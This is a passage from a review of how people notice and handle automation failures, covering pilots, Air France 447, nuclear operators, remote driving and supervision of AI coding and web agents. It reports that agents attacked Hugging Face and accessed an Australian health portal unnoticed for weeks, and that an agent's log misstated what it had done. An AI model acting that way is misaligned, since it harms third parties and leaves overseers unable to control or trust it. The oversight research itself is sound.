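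Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, reviewed 74 studies, 41 about roads, 21 about aviation, nine about shipping and three about rail. They note that pilots and ships' crews usually have more time to react than drivers, work in teams, and go through rigorous, repeated training. The table adds control rooms and remote operation, and compares three more features: how clearly a failure shows, whether it puts the operator in physical danger, and whether there is a safe stop, a state in which the machine can wait without harming anyone. The entries describe typical cases.

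| | Car | Airliner | Nuclear control room | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Often minutes or hours | Same as for the vehicle, minus the delay in the link |
| How the failure shows | A takeover request, or only the view and feel of the car | Alarms, displays and motion, which may conflict | Alarms and instruments, with the process itself out of sight | Whatever the cameras and sensors transmit |
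| Training and selection | A driving test | Strict selection, repeated training and checks | Screening, licensing exams and simulator training | Depends on the employer |
| Crew | One driver | Two or more pilots | A team with a supervisor | Often one person, sometimes with several vehicles |
| Bodily danger | Yes | Yes | Possible, but rarely immediate | None from a crash |
| Safe stop | Often, if there is time and room | None until landing | Shutdown, but the reactor still needs cooling | Often on the ground, not in the air |

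A driver who does not understand a failure can often brake to a safe stop and then work out what happened, whereas a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying while working it out.

Performance is hard to compare across these settings. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that only road research has established measures of how well people take over, namely takeover time and the quality of the driving that follows.

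### Startle and surprise in the cockpit

Aviation researchers distinguish two reactions to a sudden failure. *Startle* is an involuntary physical and emotional reaction to something abrupt, intense or threatening. If the threat continues, the heart and breathing speed up. *Surprise* occurs when an event doesn't match what people expect, and they have to make sense of it before they can deal with it.

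Startle and surprise can occur separately. Lightning can startle a pilot who knows there is a storm ahead, while a slow, unexplained change on a display can surprise a pilot without startling them. The science news service Inside Science points out that an autopilot that suddenly shuts off can cause both.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, explain how the two reactions can combine. Pilots interpret events through *frames*, mental structures learned from training and experience. If an event does not fit the current frame, they have to switch to another. Switching takes effort, and the stress of being startled makes it harder. A pilot who knows the right procedure may therefore fail to use it, because they have not recognised the situation it is for.

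Pilots seem to report surprise more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* describes a search of a US aviation incident database that found 4,361 reports mentioning surprise and 583 mentioning startle. "Surprise" is the more ordinary word, so the counts may exaggerate the difference.

In 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published an experiment on how pilots respond to familiar emergencies that arise unexpectedly. They tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies that included an engine failure, a sudden change in the wind and an aerodynamic stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the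 emergencies matched their training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They responded more slowly and made more mistakes when the emergencies surprised them.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues checked how surprised their pilots were, which Casner's team did not report doing. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight kinds of upset in a moving simulator. Each then met the same stall twice, once knowing it was coming and once believing they had moved on to an experiment about illusions of movement. For the unexpected stall, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle, so that they would be looking away from the instruments as the stall began.

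The pilots took 4.1 seconds on average to respond when surprised and 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall. Fewer of them followed each step of the recovery procedure:

| Step | Pilots out of 20, stall expected | Pilots out of 20, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
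| Used the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

Some of the delay must have come from looking back at the instruments. The distraction may also have affected the pilots' first action, because the simulated stall made one wing drop unless the pilot stopped it quickly. A pilot who looked up late would have been tempted to level the wings as well as push the nose down. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate surprise from distraction. All 20 pilots recovered safely, and they lost only about 185 feet more height when surprised.

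Surprise affected some pilots much more than others. Six followed as many steps in the surprise stall as in the expected one, while five followed three fewer. Personality might explain part of that difference, but Landman and colleagues did not test this.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a simulator, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

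Answers were 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale. Surprise had no reliable separate effect. A pilot would be only about 0.2 seconds slower at the top of the startle scale than at the bottom (4 × 0.049). By contrast, the engine failure slowed answers by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, after adjusting for startle and surprise.

These results may not conflict with those from the stall experiment. Pilots can tell an odd number from an even one without understanding what has happened to the aircraft, but they have to recognise a stall before they can choose the right procedure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their surprising events were too simple to require much rethinking.

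Lasting differences between pilots accounted for about 29% of the variation in speed that remained after adjusting for the scenario and the pilots' ratings. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less, with a correlation of −0.60. Flying hours alone would account for about 36% (0.60²) of the differences between pilots, but older pilots also slowed down less, and the analysis did not separate age from experience. Personality could explain only part of the remaining differences between pilots.

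Training can make pilots better at handling surprise, but drivers rarely get to practise with automation failures or varied, unpredictable scenarios. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots who experienced automation failures during training became less complacent. In another experiment, pilots coped better with an unexpected situation after training with varied, unpredictable scenarios than after predictable practice.

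### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. The times below come from the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators.

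| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and raised the nose. |
| 11 s | The other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". The flying pilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed. |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovered. The aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. |
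| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot raised the nose again. |
| About 1 min | All the speed displays agreed again. The aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returned. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its engines near full power. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea. |

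The Air France 447 accident killed everyone on board. The BEA attributed it partly to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

The copilot took the controls almost immediately, so takeover time does not explain what went wrong. In the car examples, a stationary car 150 m ahead sets the driver's time budget from the start, but this aircraft was still flying at a normal speed when the autopilot disconnected. The copilot's own inputs brought it to a stall within a minute.

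The stall warning was also confusing. It first sounded continuously when the wings were meeting the air at about 6 degrees. Shortly after the captain returned, it stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, even though the angle was now more than 40 degrees. About half a minute later, the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, and the warning started again as the speeds became valid. Someone who had not realised that the aircraft was stalled could have thought that lowering the nose caused the problem.

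A second pilot did not prevent the accident. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. At one point he took control and his colleague took it back almost at once, and neither announced it. Near the end, both were moving their controls at the same time.

This pilot and the captain had each practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. Casner's results suggest that this may not have been enough because pilots in training know what they will be practising.

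### Nuclear control rooms

A plant failure can take much longer to cause harm. If a valve sticks open and drains 0.5 m³ a minute from a tank that can safely lose 60 m³, the operators have two hours to notice and stop the leak. At Three Mile Island in 1979, coolant escaped through a stuck valve for more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak. Reacting a second sooner would make no difference to a failure like that. The operators need to notice the failure, diagnose it, and revise the diagnosis if it is wrong.

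*Effects of Personality Traits on Human Operators in Nuclear Power Plants* (Kim, Kim and Yun, 2018) summarises a 2015 thesis that compared the Big Five scores of candidates for US operating licences with their exam results. Among candidates for the job of reactor operator, which involves working the controls, the more conscientious did better in the written exam (a correlation of 0.50). Among candidates for senior operator, a supervisory job, the more conscientious did better in the simulator exam (0.41), and the more extraverted did worse in the written exam (−0.40).

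These correlations are large for personality research, but the p-values imply samples of only about 19 reactor operator candidates and about 55 senior operator candidates. With five traits, two exams and two groups, there are also 20 possible correlations, so one would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. The results are better evidence about who gets a licence than about who copes with a sudden failure, because passing a licensing exam takes months of study, which conscientious people may be better at, and candidates in a simulator exam expect something to go wrong.

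Kim and colleagues also describe a survey in which people who scored high on honesty, extraversion, conscientiousness or openness were more likely to say they had habits that prevent errors, such as checking their own work and stopping when unsure. The survey used questionnaires to measure both personality and habits, so the result has the same weakness as the complacency findings.

Kim and colleagues argue that personality matters little while operators can follow a procedure but a great deal when a plant behaves unexpectedly. This is plausible because a detailed procedure leaves people less room to act differently. But their main evidence is that personality predicts performance less well in skilled and semi-skilled jobs than in sales and management. Those jobs differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not involve unexpected failures.

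Another study had students act as reactor operators with a low or high level of automation. With more automation, they responded faster to its requests for input but found some checking and responding tasks more mentally demanding. Their Big Five scores were not related to how demanding they found the work, but with less automation, personality was related to how competent and useful they thought the system was. In other studies too, traits predict what people say about automation better than what they do with it. This study also tested responses to requests, which are easier than noticing a silent failure.

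### Operating a vehicle from somewhere else

In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes a vehicle from a distance. With *remote assistance*, the vehicle drives itself and alerts a person when it needs help, for example when a parked lorry blocks its lane. A remote driver has to react quickly, but a remote assistant may have time to think if the vehicle can wait safely.

Remote drivers miss cues that they would get in the vehicle. They do not feel it brake or drift unless the equipment reproduces the motion, and they may not hear it. In de Winter and colleagues' red-light failures, for example, a silent video link would have hidden the change in engine sound.

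The link also adds a delay. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the brake command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 4 m in that time. In the earlier example of a stationary car 150 m ahead, the same delay would cut the time left to start braking from 3.4 seconds to about 3.1. If the link fails completely, the operator can do nothing, so the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself.

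An operator who supervises several vehicles may already be busy when one of them needs help. Suppose one person assists ten vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help once every two hours. While the operator is helping one vehicle, the other nine will make an average of 0.225 requests (9 × 0.5 an hour × 0.05 hours). The chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−0.225) ≈ 20%

With 20 vehicles, it rises to about 38%. This assumes the requests are unrelated, but a network fault or a flooded road could trigger requests from many vehicles at once.

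The number of vehicles could also change the effect of sensation seeking. A remote operator supervising one reliable vehicle has even less to do than a driver, which should make boredom worse. Supervising several vehicles keeps the operator busy and requires divided attention, which high sensation seekers tend to be good at. High sensation seekers might therefore do worse than other people when supervising one vehicle but better when supervising several.

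A crash can't physically hurt a remote operator, although the thought of injuring someone else could still be frightening. In the laboratory, sensation seekers differed from other people mainly in how strongly they reacted to a threat to themselves, so this difference may matter less at a remote desk. It may also matter less in driving simulators, where nobody gets hurt. In terms of danger to the driver, simulator experiments on cars are more like remote driving than like driving on a road.

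The closest evidence on personality comes from the experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles, but the participants mostly corrected an automated aid and did not have to take over after a sudden failure.

### Why selection hides the effect of a trait

Airlines and power companies hire selectively, from applicants who are not a random sample of the population. If a selected group varies less in a trait than the general population, the trait will correlate less strongly with performance in that group, even if it affects each person just as much. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

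Suppose takeover times in the general population have a standard deviation of 1 second and a correlation of 0.30 with a trait. The trait then contributes a standard deviation of 0.30 seconds, and everything else contributes about 0.95. Now suppose that a selected group has only 60% of the population's spread on the trait. The trait's contribution shrinks to 0.18 seconds, but everything else still contributes 0.95. The correlation in the group is

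*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²) = 0.18 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.19

where *r* is the correlation in the population (0.30) and *u* is the group's share of the population's spread (0.6). To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, researchers would need about 226 people from the selected group, compared with about 85 from the general population. Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots, and Chen and colleagues had 26.

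A trait could therefore matter in flying even if it shows only a weak correlation among pilots, because airlines may already have turned away the people for whom the trait would cause trouble.

There is some evidence that pilots are less anxious than other people. The 20 pilots in Landman and colleagues' stall experiment averaged 29.0 on a questionnaire about lasting anxiety, compared with a norm of 36.7. Selection could explain the difference, but less anxious people may also be more likely to want to fly, or pilots may be reluctant to admit to anxiety. The lower average also does not show that pilots' scores vary less than other people's, and only less variation would weaken a correlation. If airlines ignore sensation seeking when they choose pilots, and applicants vary in it as much as anyone else, selection will not hide its effect.

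Training can instead strengthen the correlation. If it halved all the other variation in the selected group's takeover times but left the trait's effect unchanged, the correlation would rise from 0.19 to about 0.35. But training might also weaken the trait's effect by teaching everyone the same response. Personality therefore does not necessarily matter less among professionals.

### Which driving findings might hold elsewhere?

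Outside driving, the best-supported finding is that relying too much on automation does harm. Papadimitriou and colleagues found this in road and aviation research and expect it in shipping and rail too. But they also describe a ship simulator study in which the officer who trusted the autopilot most was the quickest to notice its failure. The failure was subtle, and a questionnaire distracted the officers. Five of the six officers with relevant training noticed it, compared with one of the six without. If training made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 8% of such experiments, so the benefit needs confirming with more people.

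Like drivers, people operating aircraft, control rooms and remote systems will probably respond later when they have more time. In a control room, a slow response might mean that the operators are checking before they act.

Rudin-Brown and Parker found that sensation seekers paid less attention to hazards while using cruise control. This effect is most likely to carry over to people who supervise one reliable machine alone, because in a cockpit or control room a colleague might notice what a bored operator misses. But the effect is uncertain even for cars. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator study in which sensation seeking did not predict how often drivers looked at potential hazards after taking over. Rudin-Brown and Parker measured attention while the cruise control was working, so sensation seekers might become distracted during automation and still look around properly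 once they take over.

Researchers have tested the effects of personality less in aircraft, control rooms and remote operation than in cars. The nuclear licensing and unmanned-vehicle studies used the Big Five, and neither of the two pilot experiments tested whether a personality trait predicted performance. We cannot tell from these studies whether sensation seeking affects how pilots or plant operators handle a failure.

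Some findings about drivers would have different implications in other settings. Drivers with an external locus of control intervened late when cruise control failed, which is dangerous behind a braking car, but a remote assistant whose vehicle has already stopped safely may be right to wait. The impatient drivers who switched off their automation in the fog could act on impulse, whereas a pilot has a colleague who may object, and a remote assistant may not be able to switch the automation off.

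The disinhibited drivers who slowed down after a strange event may have been safer as a result, at least when the car was weaving. But in an aircraft, slowing down can cause a stall.

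## What do people do when an AI agent they supervise goes wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, while a person sets the goal and can intervene. Like a remote operator, the supervisor works at a screen, in no physical danger, and sees only what the system displays. Most of the evidence is about programmers, who adopted agents early. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the AI company's models.

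Suppose a programmer wants a function that adds up a customer's charges and subtracts any refunds. With a coding agent, the job has five parts:

1. *Set the goal.* The programmer describes the function and may agree a plan with the agent before it starts.
2. *Approve actions.* The agent asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. If the programmer has switched on auto-approve, it goes ahead without asking.
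3. *Watch.* A running log lists what the agent is doing.
4. *Interrupt.* The programmer can stop the agent, then correct it, start again or finish the work by hand.
5. *Check the result.* The programmer can read the code, test it or both.

A visible failure happens while the agent is working. The agent might keep repeating a command that doesn't work, or start deleting the wrong files, and a programmer who sees this can interrupt it. A hidden defect is still there after the agent finishes, when there is nothing left to interrupt. For example, the agent might write a billing function that runs but ignores refunds, and only a check will reveal the problem. This resembles a silent failure in a car, except that the harm may not come until a customer gets a wrong bill weeks later.

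An approval prompt is like a takeover request with no time limit, because the agent waits for an answer unless auto-approve is on. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, so a programmer using auto-approve who takes a one-minute phone call may come back to finished work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, reports about ten actions per instruction, which works out very roughly to one action every 4.5 seconds.

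### Planning more than watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. Afterwards, they reviewed the code.

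People supervising an agent rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they noticed trouble in progress, it was often through an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent partway through did not reliably fix the problem. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, which a driver cannot do when automation fails on a motorway.

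Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 were describing their own habits. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to skip watching the agents and check only the result. Agents now run for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

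In Anthropic's session data, people similarly made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to reconstruct the agent's detailed choices. Several of the interviewed developers said they found agents' code harder to understand than their own. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

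### Approving actions one by one

An AI agent can ask its user for permission before every action so that the user can stop a dangerous one before it does harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these prompts, which the company took as a sign that many people click through without reading.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. If 97 requests out of 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will also approve 97. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they look harder at plans, but someone can reject a plan because they want something different. To test attention, researchers need to slip in a request that nobody should approve.

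Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) Anthropic then compared the testers with its *auto mode*, a form of auto-approve in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

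| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

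Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approving harmless requests may have made them complacent, but the drop could also reflect differences between testers, because each one saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start.

People are probably more careful with their own work than the test suggests, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. The test also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks a harmless command, so a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

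Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model did the grading.

Anthropic designed and paid for the test with the 1,053 testers, and it has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent and says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss because of Anthropic's involvement, but an independent team should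 repeat the experiment with people working on their own projects.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds a check for users who work this way. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, more experienced Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

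A typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a session would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% for new users, and 1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 31% for experienced ones.

The technology news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubled with experience, but even experienced users would let about two in three sessions run uninterrupted.

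Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead step in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people were no more watchful, because users on auto-approve have to interrupt to stop a bad action, whereas users who approve each action can just say no.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the beginning. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Showing that experience changes people would require following the same users over time.

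Not every interruption means that the agent has failed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. The figures also leave out failures that users should have interrupted but didn't, so they don't measure how well people notice failures.

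The agent can also return control to the user by asking a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Stopping helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that is confidently wrong will not stop to ask.

The outcome of a session that runs into trouble seems to depend on how well the person understands the task. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Novices abandoned 19% of theirs, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. About 4% of novices' troubled sessions ended in a verified success, compared with 15% for experts.

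These differences are hard to interpret because Claude rated both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. Claude could therefore have rated someone a novice because their session went badly. And giving up on a session that isn't making progress may be sensible.

### Four styles of intervention

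People also differ in how they share a task with an agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. Ten were set tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The team measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they did it and whether they then let the agent continue. A computer program sorted the participants into four groups:

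| Style | How often they step in | When | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually keep control and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Take turns with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | Leave the agent to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Give control back |

Guo and colleagues call the four groups distinct and stable, but they set the program to find four groups, which it would have done even if people varied smoothly from one extreme to the other. With 20 participants, the groups averaged five people each. The grouping came from a single round of tasks, so it cannot show whether people keep the same style for months, let alone whether the styles reflect personality.

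Participants intervened when the agent chose the wrong button, got stuck in a loop or could not handle a complicated page. They also intervened when they realised that they had not said what they wanted. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and think to name a brand only after seeing what the agent was about to buy. This complicates any comparison with driving, because a driver wants to stay on the road throughout, while a person supervising an agent may change the goal partway through and intervene even though the agent has not failed.

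Predicting when people would step in was difficult. The team trained AI models on the recorded sessions, and the best one was correct on 85.3% of steps. Always predicting no intervention would have scored the same, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. Unlike that approach, the trained model identified some interventions, but it still missed many or predicted them at the wrong time.

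A hands-off supervisor may be inattentive, or may be watching closely and see nothing worth correcting. The four measures cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need to plant a failure and see which supervisors find it.

### Checking work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in the work of a coding agent. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with it. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a visible failure that made an automatic test fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden defect that the test didn't catch. Participants had to get the code to pass the test before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the test covered only basic functions.

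They readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), even though they nearly always did some checking of their own. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded result | 71 |
| Did more than run the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
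| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two by reading and editing the code.

Most of the loss came from checks that could not have found the defect. In one task, a billing function like the one described earlier ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not realise what it meant.

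The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they had caught the defect, but they gave the rating afterwards, so catching it may have raised the rating.

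Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing how to use an agent does not seem to be enough to tell whether its work is right.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came in the task right after a visible failure, people fixed 12 out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one out of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The evidence for improvement after feedback is stronger. After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from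 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain.

The overall rate of 39% applies to these particular defects. People fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. The tasks were short and unimportant, and one participant said there was little reason to put in more effort. People might check important work more carefully, but it is also likely to involve much more code.

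The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used some of the same shortcuts at work. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done. They skimmed code instead of reading it, and tended to trust the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. These shortcuts save a lot of time and may usually do no harm, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a requirement.

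People who check a web agent's work have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants asked an agent whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

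Another participant was ordering a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error.

The second study tested different summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two summaries were tested on different tasks, so they may not account for the whole gap. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still make an error such as misreading a price.

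The last study tested a display built around the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 12 people, but they are a reason to test whether a clearer display helps people catch errors rather than assume it does.

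### Noticing can take weeks

In all these experiments, the researchers gave people the agent's work and asked them to check it. Outside the laboratory, people may not check an agent's work until long after it has acted. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this delay can be, even at a company that builds agents.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible.

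An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal on 18 June. OpenAI says it found out in mid-August, about eight weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not noticed the breach either and will investigate why its systems failed to detect it.

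These delays are not comparable with drivers' takeover times, because they are the delays of organisations and the dates do not show whether any individual was watching the agents at the time. But they show that an agent's failure can go unnoticed for far longer than any of the experiments lasted. OpenAI found the June access only because the July attack led it to review earlier activity.

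## Does the personality evidence carry over to people who supervise AI agents?

No published study seems to have measured sensation seeking, impulsivity, locus of control or the Big Five in people supervising AI agents and then tested how they handled a failure. The case for or against applying the earlier findings to them therefore rests on argument and related research.

Some researchers have measured the Big Five traits of people who work with agents as teammates. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned personalities to agents through their instructions, to see how these combined with those of their human teammates. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) uses Big Five scores only to check that its comparison groups were similar. Neither paper shows which people would catch an agent's mistake.

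People differ in how much freedom they give an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). For each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning, developers rated the autonomy they gave their agents from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

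Personality could be part of that 27.6%, but so could experience, an employer's rules or a habit of picking high numbers on questionnaires. The survey did not measure any personality traits. The closest evidence comes from an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which developers with more tolerance for risk were willing to accept more autonomy from AI. However, this result reflects what developers said they would accept, not what they did.

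### Who follows bad advice?

The evidence is better on who accepts wrong answers from an AI. Several studies of this measure *need for cognition*, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, includes an item about preferring things that need little thought. Someone who agrees with it might also prefer not to read an agent's code.

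Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100. In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant. On some puzzles, chosen at random, the assistant confidently gave the tempting wrong answer.

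People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

The results for need for cognition were mixed. High scorers consulted the assistant less and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. But once people had consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice in either of the first two experiments. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments (1,372 people), each standard deviation increase in need for cognition was associated with 54% lower odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. This comparison leaves out people who rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong, so it partly measures how good people are at puzzles.

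Need for cognition also had only a small influence in the pooled results. On average, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. This ratio would fall to about 13 (16.07 × 0.83) for someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, but rise to about 45 (16.07 × 2.81) for someone one standard deviation higher in trust in AI.

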